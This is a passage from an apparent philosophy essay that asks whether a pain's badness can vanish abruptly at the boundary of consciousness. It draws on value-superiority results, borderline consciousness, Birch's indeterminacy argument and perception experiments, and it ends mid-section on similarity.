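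Critics have compared drawing the moral line at consciousness with a prejudice in favour of our own species. Peter Singer argues that equal interests matter equally, whether they belong to a human or an octopus, but he gives no weight to things that are not conscious. Shelly Kagan replies that if favouring humans is mere prejudice, so is favouring conscious beings. Andrew Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, thinks the two cases differ. An octopus clearly has interests, because things can go better or worse for it, so someone who discounts its pain gives unequal weight to equal interests. No non-conscious thing clearly has interests, so someone who ignores a stone does not appear to be discounting any.

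This defends the line well against people who think stones might matter morally, and probably against those who think houseplants might. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Andrew Lee points out that it is odd to ask whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. But we can sensibly ask whether a woman in Q, who is clutching her jaw and begging for a dentist, is worse off than she would be with healthy teeth. She normally has conscious experiences, so on Lee's theory things can go better or worse for her, but the theory leaves open whether Q makes them go worse.

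A creature whose signals could never reach more than nineteen systems is a harder case. Andrew Lee's theory implies that nothing is good or bad for it. But his argument against Kagan requires only that non-conscious things do not *clearly* have interests, and it may be unclear whether a creature so much like us has interests. The physicalist who says that Q is harmless needs the stronger claim that such creatures have no interests.

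### Why the gap looks arbitrary

Suppose a dentist has one dose of painkiller, with one patient in P and a thousand others in Q. According to the physicalist, she should treat the patient in P. Even if she had a thousand doses to spare, she would have no reason to treat the others, except to stop the noise they make. When her assistant asks why, the dentist points to a small region that is active on the first patient's scan but not on the others'. The assistant may reasonably feel that this explains very little.

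We accept abrupt lines in law. In many countries people may vote on their eighteenth birthday but not the day before, although their judgment barely changes in a day. Legislators set a fixed age because assessing each person would be expensive, and officials might abuse the power to do so. On most views of morality, nobody decided that pain should be bad, so reasons like these cannot explain why the badness begins with the twentieth system.

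The physicalist could reply that the twentieth system may do something that none of the others does, such as making the damage signal available to the patient as something happening to *her*. This would make the moral gap look much less arbitrary. But since whether a difference is small depends on how we measure it, this would also suggest that P and Q are not really very similar, which a defender of the small-differences principle could accept.

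If the twentieth system is just one more system, the physicalist has to say that its importance has no further explanation. Nobody can prove her wrong, because some moral facts may have no explanation. But such facts usually concern things whose importance we can recognise, such as suffering or betrayal. She has to treat "it hurts" as a complete explanation while admitting that the only difference in this case is one extra broadcast.

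### Equality above a threshold

Philosophers have a similar disagreement about human equality. People differ in intelligence, self-control and moral sensitivity, yet most of us think they have the same moral status. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls based this equality on the capacity to have a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good. On his view, anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice, and having more of it does not strengthen the claim. He compared this to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is inside just as much as the centre is.

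In "What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?" (1999), Richard Arneson asked why the threshold should matter so much. If a capacity gives people their moral status, it is puzzling that having much more of it adds nothing to that status, while having slightly less than the minimum means lacking it. The same question arises for the physicalist, who thinks that a broadcast to twenty systems is terrible and a broadcast to nineteen is harmless.

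She could take some comfort from the comparison. Most people are more certain that humans are equals than of any principle about small differences. If we keep believing in human equality without a fully satisfying answer to Arneson, perhaps we can also keep believing in the moral line at consciousness.

But we can believe that people well above the threshold are equals without believing that status drops sharply just below it. Infants don't yet have the capacity Rawls describes, which is why he counted the potential for it, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may never have it. Yet few of us conclude that the interests of either group hardly count. Our judgements about people near this threshold are therefore closer to the small-differences principle than to the physicalist's view.

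In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), Ian Carter replies to Arneson that when we respect people as agents, we treat them as opaque: we decline to look inside them and grade their abilities. He argues that it would be degrading for the state to rank citizens by how well they can run their own lives, even if its rankings were accurate. So once people have the minimum capacities of an agent, we have a moral reason not to ask how far their capacities exceed that minimum. The threshold matters because it marks where this kind of respect becomes appropriate.

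Carter's reply gives the threshold a purpose, but the physicalist's line between P and Q has none. She would need a similar reason to treat P and Q so differently, beyond repeating that P is conscious. Carter's own reason does not help her, because a dentist shouldn't treat a toothache as opaque. The dentist should find out how bad it is, so that she can treat the worst pains first. And nobody can tell whether a groaning patient is in P or Q without looking inside.

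A reply like Carter's might support a different claim, that all conscious beings have equal status however rich or poor their experience is. Andrew Lee comes close to this. He holds that if consciousness comes in degrees, anything with a positive degree of it can fare well or badly, and that having more of it does not make a being more of a welfare subject. He compares this with having mass, which is true of anything whose mass is greater than zero. The line between none and some seems less arbitrary than the line between nineteen and twenty. But a creature just above zero may have very little at stake, so this view does not require a large jump in how good or bad things are.

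### Very faint feelings

Chalmers uses the same kind of reasoning as the small-differences principle, although he is sympathetic to drawing the moral line at consciousness. He defends the moral status of Vulcans, who feel neither pleasure nor pain, by comparing them with humans whose joys and sufferings are all extremely faint. Some real people have part of this condition. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is insensitive to pain and feels little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences. Severe depression can greatly reduce the capacity for pleasure.

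If Vulcans do not matter and humans with very faint feelings matter as much as everybody else, then a tiny difference between the two makes a huge moral difference, and Chalmers asks how it could. If these humans matter only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range seem to matter much less than more emotional people, which he finds monstrous. Suppose Vulcans have an emotional range of 0, people with very faint feelings 0.01 and typical humans 1. Anyone who thinks Vulcans do not matter must place a large moral difference somewhere between 0 and 1, but a sudden jump between 0 and 0.01 and a steady rise from 0.01 to 1 are both hard to believe. Chalmers concludes that Vulcans matter about as much as we do.

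The physicalist may like this conclusion, but her own answer about consciousness makes the argument hard for her to use. Her opponent can copy that answer and say that feeling is itself the relevant difference, however faint. If she replies that such a faint feeling could not matter so much, her opponent can ask why a single receiving system could matter so much.

Chalmers is in a better position because he argues that consciousness is not physical, so he can say that a being with experience differs greatly in nature from one without any. He cannot say this about Vulcans and people with very faint feelings, because their experiences are almost the same. A version of his question also applies to a view he finds somewhat attractive, on which any consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full moral status. Two animals might differ only in that one has a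 single dim conscious thought each day. Chalmers says that the claim about full status is far from clear, and that evidence of conscious thought in animals might force him to add further conditions.

His argument is about the status of beings, not the value of states. A faint pain is only slightly bad, so as pains become fainter, their badness can shrink smoothly to nothing. Vulcans seem to matter largely because they think and have projects. If two creatures experience only a dim light, except that one also feels a trace of pleasure, it is easy to believe that the difference hardly matters. This judgement fits the small-differences principle as well as Chalmers's judgement about Vulcans does.

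### Superior goods and their neighbours

A mathematical result about goods seems at first to help the physicalist. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) examine the idea that some goods are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser good can outweigh them. Parfit, for instance, thought that a century of ecstasy would be better than an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes.

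They call an object A *strongly superior* to an object B if a single A is better than any number of Bs, and *weakly superior* if some number of As, taken together, is better than any number of Bs. They assume that we can rank any two objects, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that an extra copy of an object always makes a collection better. The objects need not be pleasures or even mental states, as they point out in their earlier paper *Millian Superiorities*.

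They prove that if the first member of a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, some member is weakly superior to the one immediately after it. Some member is also weakly superior to the next if the first is strongly superior to the last, because strong superiority implies weak superiority.

To prove this, take a sequence A, B, C, and suppose that ten As are better than any number of Cs. If A is not weakly superior to B, then some number of Bs, say a thousand, must be at least as good as the ten As. Those thousand Bs are then better than any number of Cs, so B is weakly superior to C. The same reasoning applies to a sequence of any finite length.

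Arrhenius and Rabinowicz illustrate the possibilities with three objects worth 5, 3 and 2. Each further copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before it, so the total for each object approaches but never reaches a limit.

| Object | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is better than any number of Cs, so A is strongly superior to C. But three Bs are better than one A, and three Cs are better than one B, so A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C. A is only weakly superior to B, and B to C, because two As are better than any number of Bs, and two Bs are better than any number of Cs. Yet one A is worth only 2 more than one B, and one B only 1 more than one C. An object can therefore be weakly superior to another without being vastly better than it.

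We must therefore either deny that a series of slight worsenings ever leads from a superior good to an inferior one, or accept that superiority is less dramatic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the answer may differ between pleasures and lives. It is hard to believe that enough pleasures of one intensity are better than any number of very slightly less intense pleasures. A similar claim about lives is easier to believe if welfare includes goods other than pleasure.

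We can reverse the definitions to apply them to bad states. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* does this for a companion result, that one bad thing can be worse than any number of another even if nothing in the chain between them is worse than any number of its neighbour. Take a similarity chain that starts with a toothache, and suppose that enough toothaches are worse than any number of the states at the far end. Then the chain must contain two neighbours such that enough copies of one are worse than any number of copies of the other. Both could be conscious pains or both could be non-conscious states, so the pair need not lie at the boundary of consciousness, and one need not be much worse than the other.

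If the chain ends in a neutral state, the result is almost trivial. Adding more neutral states never makes things worse, so a single state with a value of −0.5 is worse than any number of them. The special pair can be the last slightly bad state and the first neutral one, however gradually the badness fades. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz exclude neutral objects by assuming that extra copies always add value, but their proof of this result does not depend on that assumption.

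The result also holds whether or not neighbours in the sequence resemble each other, so it does not settle whether the physically similar neighbours in a similarity chain must also be similar in value, which is what the physicalist and her critics disagree about. The physicalist can still use it to reply to anyone who thinks that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as a year of torture, since that person already has to accept that somewhere a slight change makes an unexpected kind of difference. But that difference appears only when we compare large collections, whereas the physicalist claims that a single P is terrible and a single Q is not bad at all.

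Larger breaks follow if we assume that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that on this assumption weak superiority implies strong superiority. Some object in the sequence must then be strongly superior to the next, meaning that one copy of it is better than any number of copies of the next. The objects in the table violate the assumption, because three Bs are better than one A but six Bs are not better than two As. Organic unities can violate it too, so someone who accepts them can avoid the larger break.

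If the badness of different people's pains simply adds up, even a slightly bad Q becomes important when enough people are in it. If Q has a value of −1, then 101 people in Q are worse off overall than one person with a toothache. A physicalist who accepts addition and would always treat the person with the toothache, however many people are in Q, has to say that Q is not bad at all.

### Letting morality draw the line

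The physicalist might instead try to explain why the moral boundary and the boundary of consciousness coincide. Gough proposes that a being's moral status is part of what determines whether it is conscious, a view he calls "the moral option". In his preferred version, conscious beings are those with whom it is appropriate to empathise in a way that engages our moral feelings, and this empathy is appropriate partly because they have moral status.

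Gough's main evidence comes from the debate about whether fish feel pain. Scientists on both sides largely agree that injured fish learn to avoid the cause, behave differently when given painkillers, and will give up other things to get them. They disagree about how similar to us a fish must be before these responses count as pain. Gough thinks that moral concerns guide their choice of criteria. For example, researchers seem to care that a fish will give up a lot for a painkiller because this suggests that the fish is in a bad state, not that it is protecting itself from damage.

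This may show only that scientists look for the kind of consciousness that would matter, not that morality helps determine what consciousness is. But the proposal has a clear advantage. Alice and Bob's disagreement about a computer suggested earlier that moral standing cannot depend on what the word "conscious" happens to refer to. For Gough, what the word refers to depends on moral standing, so his proposal can explain why everything we correctly call conscious has moral standing.

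The obvious objection is that Gough has reversed the explanation. We usually think that a patient matters because she can feel, but on his view she can feel partly because she matters. Gough replies with a distinction from the philosopher Brian Epstein. A pot's shape and resistance to heat *ground* its being a teapot. Facts about how people make tea explain why a teapot needs those features, and they *anchor* the category. In the same way, moral facts might anchor the category of conscious beings, while a patient's consciousness still helps explain why she matters. Gough also allows that two facts could each partly explain the other.

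The distinction answers the charge of circularity. But if certain physical features count as consciousness because beings with those features have moral status, the physicalist still needs to explain why those features confer it and very similar ones do not. We can answer the corresponding question about teapots, since a pot that melts is no use for making tea. The moral option does not explain why a brain that can broadcast to twenty systems should have a status that a brain limited to nineteen lacks.

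Gough thinks that every conscious being has moral status, but that some non-conscious beings do too. He counts people in comas among these and is open to including rainforests. On his view, then, a creature limited to nineteen systems could matter morally without being conscious.

The moral option is even less informative about P and Q when they are states of the same person. Gough distinguishes what makes a being conscious from what makes one of its states conscious, and he allows that the second may have nothing to do with morality. He uses this to explain why nobody has to consult her moral beliefs to find out whether her tooth hurts. The patient with the rotten molar has moral status in both P and Q, but this doesn't settle how bad Q is for her.

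## Whether consciousness begins gradually or sharply

The moral contagion argument fails if pains always fade to almost nothing before consciousness stops. A physicalist could then keep both the small-differences principle and the view that unfelt states are harmless.

### Two ways for a toothache to end

Suppose that every pain has an intensity *i*, from 0 to 100, and a degree of consciousness *c*, from 0 for a non-conscious state to 1 for a fully conscious one. We could calculate the value of a pain in two ways:

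V₁ = −i · c

V₂ = −i if c is greater than 0, and 0 if c is 0

Under the first formula, a pain becomes less bad as it becomes less conscious, while under the second, how bad a conscious pain is depends only on its intensity. The table shows a toothache of intensity 100 at decreasing degrees of consciousness.

| Degree of consciousness | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −100 |
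| 0.1 | −10 | −100 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first formula, value reaches zero exactly where consciousness does. The last conscious states are hardly bad, so the non-conscious states closest to them can be neutral without a sudden change in value. With the second formula, value goes from −100 to 0 at the last step, however small that step is, and the physicalist faces the full moral contagion argument.

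The small-differences principle limits how steeply value can change, so even a gradual change can be too steep. Let *w* be the physical distance over which *c* falls from 1 to 0. If *c* falls evenly, the value of the toothache changes by 100/*w* per unit. With a limit of 10 per unit, *w* must be at least 10. If consciousness fades out over 20 units, the rate is 5, and all non-conscious states can be neutral. If it fades out over 4 units, the rate is 25, which exceeds the limit, so the nearest non-conscious state must have a value of −60 or worse.

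One might think that a half-conscious toothache is as bad as a fully conscious one, and that its badness starts to fall only when *c* drops below 0.1. The whole fall would then happen in the last tenth of the transition, so the transition would have to be at least 100 units wide to stay within the same limit. Giving more importance to faintly conscious pains brings us closer to the second formula.

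### Intense but barely conscious

The first formula gives a pain of intensity 100 a value of only −5 if its degree of consciousness is 0.05. A dentist would then have to treat a fully conscious ache of intensity 6 before this barely conscious agony, and twenty minutes of the agony would be no worse than one minute of the same pain at full consciousness. This seems plainly wrong if we picture a patient who wakes too early from an anaesthetic, groggy and in terrible pain.

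But the groggy patient may be a bad example. The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) distinguishes wakefulness, which comes in degrees, from phenomenal consciousness, which it treats as all or nothing. A patient going under anaesthetic may be only just awake, but there is definitely something it is like to be only just awake. Even those who reject the all-or-nothing view should accept that *c* cannot measure wakefulness, because a half-asleep person can be in agony.

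People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. Andrew Lee, in *The Light & the Room*, points out that this could mean two things. Consciousness might be the light, which makes a creature feel some way at all, or the illuminated room, which is what it feels like to be that creature. Some rooms have more in them than others, but *c* can't measure how much is in the room either, because a creature whose only experience was agony would have a very bare room and be very badly off. The first formula therefore requires degrees of the light itself.

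Some philosophers think the idea of degrees of consciousness is confused, but Andrew Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that the main objections to it fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. On their view, "conscious" is sometimes a gradable adjective, one that combines with words like "more" or "slightly" and is associated with a property that comes in degrees. If they are right, we can sensibly ask whether an agony could be slightly conscious, but we can't answer that question from grammar alone.

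If consciousness is global broadcasting, *c* might be the share of the brain's systems that a damage signal reaches. A defender of the first formula then has to say whether wider broadcasting makes a pain *feel* stronger. If it does, a strong signal that reaches very few systems is only a mild pain, and an intense but barely conscious pain is impossible. The fading view then avoids the unwelcome implication that an intense pain hardly matters.

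Suppose instead that wider broadcasting only makes a pain easier to report, remember and plan around. A narrowly broadcast agony then feels as awful as a widely broadcast one, and it is hard to see why it should matter less. Babies cannot report their pains or plan around them, but we don't discount their pains for that reason. The best reply for a defender of fading value is therefore that felt intensity and consciousness always disappear together, but this is a claim about how pain works and could turn out to be false.

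### Borderline pains

A state can be only slightly conscious without being a borderline case of consciousness, just as a child with one penny has very little money but definitely has some. A borderline case is like that of a man who is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *Borderline consciousness* that consciousness also has borderline cases, in which experience is neither definitely present nor definitely absent.

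Schwitzgebel argues by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious things, or the line is blurred. He sets the first two options aside as very hard to believe. He adds that most people who accept one of them will still face a version of the choice between a sharp and a blurred line, as panpsychists do when they ask where simple experiences combine. He argues against a sharp line by pointing out that most scientific theories identify consciousness with something that comes in degrees. On a broadcasting theory, for example, we can ask how many systems must receive a signal, and for how long. Even snails and jellyfish use nerve signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and the theory sets no exact threshold for how much coordination is enough.

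Someone who believes in a sharp line might say that consciousness arrives suddenly and fully, as ice does when water freezes. Schwitzgebel replies that if such a dramatic change always happened at the boundary, we would expect memory, attention and the control of action to change at the same moment. In sleep and anaesthesia they often do not. If consciousness could appear in full while all of these stayed nearly the same, it would make hardly any difference to what a creature does.

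She might say instead that consciousness arrives in a tiny amount, which Schwitzgebel calls a "luminous penny". This would suit the fading view, because the first conscious pain would be almost nothing. But it is hard to find a creature with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, and anyone who keeps looking in simpler and simpler things ends up close to panpsychism. In something as complicated as a brain, Schwitzgebel expects either a large, sudden change or "the gradual fade-in of something much richer than a penny".

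If the first definitely conscious states are already rich, the first definite pain may already be intense, which is a problem for anyone who hoped that all pains near the boundary would be slight. States just short of definite consciousness would include borderline pains, and we would have to decide how bad those are.

Suppose that a signal is definitely conscious if it reaches sixteen or more systems, definitely not conscious if it reaches twelve or fewer, and borderline if it reaches thirteen, fourteen or fifteen. Suppose also that the signal is equally strong in every case and that every conscious state has a value of −100. We could count signals as conscious from thirteen, fourteen, fifteen or sixteen systems upward without misusing the word. Whichever threshold we choose, value jumps from −100 to 0 in a single step. On this view of vagueness, a blurred boundary makes the location of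 the jump indeterminate but does not remove the jump.

We could instead give borderline pains intermediate values. A signal that reaches fifteen systems is conscious under three of the four acceptable lines, so we might give it −75. Fourteen systems would get −50 and thirteen would get −25. Value now changes gradually, but the steps of 25 still exceed the limit of 10. We would need at least nine borderline states to bring every step down to 10.

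This also treats a borderline pain like an uncertain one. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient is in agony, we may reasonably count her pain at half its value when we decide whom to treat, but there is still a fact about whether she is in agony, and in a borderline case there is no such fact. A physicalist who says that the borderline pain really is half as bad has to think that badness varies with the amount of broadcasting, whether or not the signal definitely counts as conscious. She can accept this, but it moves her some way towards Geoffrey Lee's view that the boundary of consciousness has no special importance.

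### Whether the boundary must be sharp

Many philosophers reject borderline consciousness because they can't imagine it. When we try to imagine an experience that is neither definitely present nor definitely absent, we imagine a faint or confused one, which is definitely present. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody could imagine a borderline experience in the way this objection requires. It is like demanding that a shade between blue and green match a sample of definite green before we agree that the shade exists. There is nothing definite that it is like to be in a borderline state, so our failure to imagine one is weak evidence that such states don't exist.

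Jonathan Simon gave a more careful argument for sharpness in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), which Schwitzgebel discusses. Simon holds that if "conscious" is vague, there must be a description of a borderline case that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. For "bald", we can describe the hair on somebody's head. A description of nerve cells won't work for "conscious", because a competent speaker can always wonder whether a creature with those nerve cells feels anything. Describing someone who is slowly falling asleep, or who is listening to quieter and quieter sounds, won't work either, because each description is compatible with experience stopping at a precise moment.

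Schwitzgebel replies that this may only reveal a gap in our understanding of the concept. People in 1500 might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that the line between living and non-living things is sharp. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth, yet their words still referred to gold and to life. This is a good reply for a reductive physicalist, who already thinks that having a toothache does not reveal what a toothache is, but it will not convince somebody who thinks that it does.

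In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye accepts an argument from each side. He thinks that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but also that it cannot be vague, because we cannot conceive of borderline cases. His solution is that all matter has a basic property, which he calls consciousness\*, that has no borderline cases. A creature is conscious when matter with this property is arranged in the right way, roughly the one that broadcasting theories describe, and whether an arrangement is right can be a borderline matter. Schwitzgebel objects that Tye has added a new basic property to nature to meet a requirement we should have rejected, that borderline cases be imaginable.

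Tye's sharp property also helps little in deciding how far value spreads. P, the toothache, and Q, the physically similar non-conscious state, both occur in brains made of matter that has consciousness\*. They differ only in arrangement, which Tye allows to be vague.

In 1996 Tye treated a tone that fades into silence as a borderline case of conscious hearing. He now thinks that the listener is conscious throughout, hearing a tone at first and silence at the end. Many toothaches may fade in the same way, with the patient fully conscious while there is less and less pain to feel. In the formulas, *i* falls and *c* does not. Such cases are common, but we can learn nothing from them about a pain that stops being conscious while its signal stays strong.

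Simon's chapter in *The Importance of Being Conscious* is titled "The Moral Case for the Determinacy of Consciousness". A simple argument of this kind starts from the second formula, on which a conscious agony is terrible and the same signal without consciousness is harmless. If there were no fact about whether a creature's agony was conscious, there would be no fact about whether anything terrible was happening to it. That is very hard to accept about an animal writhing in front of us. The conclusion is that there is always a fact about whether an agony is conscious.

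A reductive physicalist can gain little from this argument. If the boundary is always sharp and an intense pain can lie beside it, she again has to accept either that Q is bad or that value jumps. She may also have to doubt that consciousness is physical at all, since nearly every physical property that might be consciousness has borderline cases. She can avoid both results by denying that the boundary is always sharp and saying that value fades as states approach the borderline. There would then be no fact about whether some creature was in a barely bad state or a neutral one, which is much easier to accept.

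### Two candidates for one word

Birch thinks such borderline cases are a minor problem compared with another kind of indeterminacy. His paper *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (2022) begins with the idea that when a conscious being's interests register in experience, for instance as pain, they deserve higher priority than the interests of a non-conscious being that behaves similarly. He then asks whether there is always a fact about which animals have such interests.

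One of his examples is a 2021 study in which Robyn Crook injected Bock's pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot, but stopped when she numbed it with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chambers where they had been injected and to prefer those where they had been given pain relief. Animal welfare scientists widely treat such behaviour as evidence of pain, but this leaves open whether the pain is conscious.

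Birch argues that whether consciousness begins gradually or sharply has no answer if type-B physicalism, a popular form of physicalism, is true. Type-B physicalists hold that experiences are physical, but that nobody could work this out by reflecting on the concept of experience. They have to say that many of our natural beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that it is irreducible, so those beliefs can't explain what the word "conscious" refers to. We can't leave the matter to experts either, as we can with "arthritis", because the textbooks on consciousness refer us back to our own experiences. The only facts left to explain the reference are that we apply the concept to certain states of our own and that some physical property is present whenever we do.

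More than one property is present, a problem David Papineau had already pointed out. Birch uses F for the functional property, such as global broadcasting, and N for the neural mechanism that carries it out in human brains. In humans, F and N always occur together. An octopus may well have F but probably lacks N, which seems to depend on the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved in mammals. If nothing makes "conscious" refer to F rather than N, there is no fact about whether the octopus is conscious.

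Papineau compares this with a word for whale oil in a community that later starts using a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. Before anyone had encountered the new product, nothing settled whether the word applied to it. Schwitzgebel doubts that consciousness is like this. He thinks that our experiences share one obvious property, and that "conscious" refers to that property even though we don't know what it is physically. A type-B physicalist can ask him what makes F, rather than N, the obvious property.

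The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a way to choose between them. He suggests that a concept refers to whatever explains the success of the inferences we make with it. For example, if I consciously see a face, I can infer that I will probably remember it. Birch replies that we can explain this success equally well by describing how broadcasting feeds memory or by describing the nerve cells that do it. Octopuses could help us decide, since they might have F without N. But we would first have to know whether our inferences about octopus consciousness were correct, which is the question we wanted Shea's test to answer.

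We still have to decide how to treat the octopus. We might choose either F or N and then stick to the choice. Birch finds this deeply uncomfortable, because the fate of all birds, fish and octopuses would depend on an arbitrary decision. He imagines birds that evolve the ability to think about ethics and consciousness. Their word for consciousness would be indeterminate between F and the neural mechanism in their own brains, so they could consistently choose the bird mechanism and treat human beings as non-conscious.

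We might instead treat every indeterminate case as if it were conscious. But then, if we could save only one of two animals from torture, it would make no difference that one was definitely conscious and the other was an indeterminate case. If we avoid this by giving definite cases extra weight, or absolute priority, the birds may do the same and put mammals second. Birch concludes that every option has troubling consequences. He takes this as a reason to hope that type-B physicalism is false, but not as evidence against it.

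This indeterminacy could not help value to fade, because F and N are two different boundaries, often far apart, rather than two ends of one blurred boundary. It does not make P or Q indeterminate either. P occurs in a human brain and has both properties. If losing one receiving system removes both F and the neural mechanism for it, Q has neither. But if Birch is right, the concept of consciousness could have picked out either boundary equally well, which makes it harder to believe that an enormous amount of value appears exactly at one of them.

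### How much indeterminacy ethics can tolerate

Kammerer uses these ideas to argue against the moral importance of consciousness, and this argument is separate from his doubts about introspection. Dung reconstructs it as follows.

1. For a wide range of beings, there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
2. If consciousness is what gives beings moral status, there is then no fact about whether these beings have moral status.
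3. But it is not true of a wide range of beings that there is no fact about their moral status.
4. Therefore, consciousness is not what gives beings moral status.

Kammerer supports the first premise with both the choice between F and N and a point from Peter Carruthers. Even if consciousness is broadcasting, nothing about how humans introspect determines how closely a rabbit's broadcasting must resemble ours to count as consciousness. We could decide by convention that rabbits count as conscious, but then what we owe them would depend on a convention, which the third premise rules out.

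Dung replies first that the most radical indeterminacy arises only for type-B physicalists. According to type-A physicalists, we think of consciousness as something physical or functional, and our ordinary beliefs about it help determine what the word refers to. For instance, we believe that someone who reports seeing a cup is usually conscious of it, and that a machine that only looks up its answers in a huge table is not conscious. Similarly, people picked out water as a clear liquid that freezes at a certain temperature, and the word "water" turned out to refer to H₂O. Dung argues that we have better reason to believe that consciousness matters than to believe type-B physicalism, so if they conflict, we should give up type-B physicalism.

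Many physicalists would find this hard to accept. They adopted the type-B view because our concept of how a toothache feels doesn't seem to be a concept of any functional role, and people who are impressed by how bad a toothache feels are especially likely to agree. Our ordinary beliefs also may not settle whether consciousness is F or N. One of Dung's examples is the belief that a brain as complex and interconnected as ours is normally enough for consciousness, which is true in either case.

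Dung's second reply is better. Once we set aside the choice between F and N, only ordinary borderline cases remain, and Dung thinks these are probably rare. If broadcasting is a real division in nature, most animals will fall clearly on one side or the other. He adds that ethics already contains borderline cases. If you are obliged to give $10 a month to charity but not $1 million, there is no particular cent at which the obligation clearly stops. Basing moral status on preferences or rationality would also produce borderline cases, and desire, Kammerer's preferred alternative, is at least as vague as consciousness.

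But the charity example is easy to accept because so little depends on each cent. The reasons to give can weaken gradually as the sum rises, just as badness fades in the first formula. With the second formula, there is no fact about whether a borderline pain is as bad as agony or not bad at all. Although such cases are rare, each would still be very strange. Dung's defence therefore works best for people who think that value fades near the boundary, but they have to explain why an intense pain there would hardly matter, or why there could not be one.

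### What people report seeing

To find out whether consciousness begins gradually, psychologists have asked people what they see. In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often miss the second if it comes a few tenths of a second after the first. Participants rated how visible the second target, a word, was by moving a cursor along a scale of 21 positions, from not seen to maximally visible. They mostly used the two ends of the scale, reporting that during the blink they either saw the word about as well as at other times or did not see it at all.

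Sergent and Dehaene took their results to support the theory that brain activity "ignites", meaning that a signal either dies away or suddenly spreads through much of the brain and sustains itself. A boundary this sharp would leave little room for slightly conscious states.

Other researchers soon found more gradual reports. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard showed people simple shapes very briefly and let them develop their own categories for how clearly they had seen the shapes. This produced a four-step scale, with a "brief glimpse" and an almost clear experience between seeing nothing and seeing clearly. Overgaard and colleagues used the scale again in 2006 and concluded that conscious perception is continuous. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis and Roy de Kleijn re-examined the attentional blink and found that the all-or-none pattern appeared only under particular conditions. People gave more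 graded answers when the task or the measure of awareness changed. Schwitzgebel cites a 2021 study whose title, *Conscious perception can be both graded and discrete*, fairly describes the evidence as a whole.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, published a test of ignition in *Nature*. Supporters of two rival theories, global workspace theory (the main broadcasting theory) and integrated information theory, agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners that track blood flow, sensors that detect magnetic fields and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists predicted ignition when an image appeared and again when it disappeared, since the contents of consciousness change both times. The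 researchers found information about the images in part of the frontal cortex, but generally no ignition when the images disappeared. Some results also went against integrated information theory.

This result weakens one reason for expecting a sharp boundary, but it is not evidence for a gradual one. The images were all easy to see, so the experiment did not compare seen images with unseen or barely seen ones. A theory that is wrong about what happens when a picture vanishes could still be right about what happens when a faint one first becomes visible.

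Applying any of these studies to a toothache raises further difficulties. They test vision, and a brief glimpse of a word may be a poor guide to pain. They also depend partly on what people can report. The experience may fade smoothly even if reports come in steps, because people may report nothing until it is strong enough. And if reports are graded, people may be describing how much of a word they saw, or how sure they are, when the experience was definitely present each time.

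Suppose better experiments showed that damage signals in human brains always either ignite or die away. Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden changes may be typical, but he points out that even water does not freeze in an instant, and that a close enough look reveals states in between. If the number of brain systems receiving a signal rose from twelve to twenty in a twentieth of a second, it might still pass through thirteen, fourteen and fifteen. Those states would be too brief to cause anyone much suffering, even if they were very bad while they lasted.

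Ignition would therefore mean that brains rarely stay near the boundary, which matters a great deal to patients, but it would not show how bad staying there would be. A drug or an injury might hold a brain at fourteen systems for an hour, and the moral contagion argument is about the moral value of that hour.

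## Which similarities carry value

The small-differences principle has no consequences until somebody chooses a measure of similarity, and different measures spread the badness of a toothache to different things. If we count receiving systems, a brain that stays at fourteen for an hour is close to a toothache. If we compare brains by temperature or by distance from Paris, the same brain may be even closer to a toothache or very far from one.

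### Alike in what respect?

Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respect. For example, which suitcases at an airport check-in are most alike depends on who is comparing them. A bystander notices their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going.

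Counting shared properties doesn't help us measure similarity. Suppose that for every set of things there is a property of belonging to that set, and consider four things: the toothache P, its non-conscious neighbour Q, the state of an anaesthetised brain, and a pebble. They form sixteen sets, including the empty set. Exactly four of these contain both P and Q, and the same number contain both P and the pebble. In a universe of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties of this kind, so by this count the toothache is no more like Q than like the pebble.

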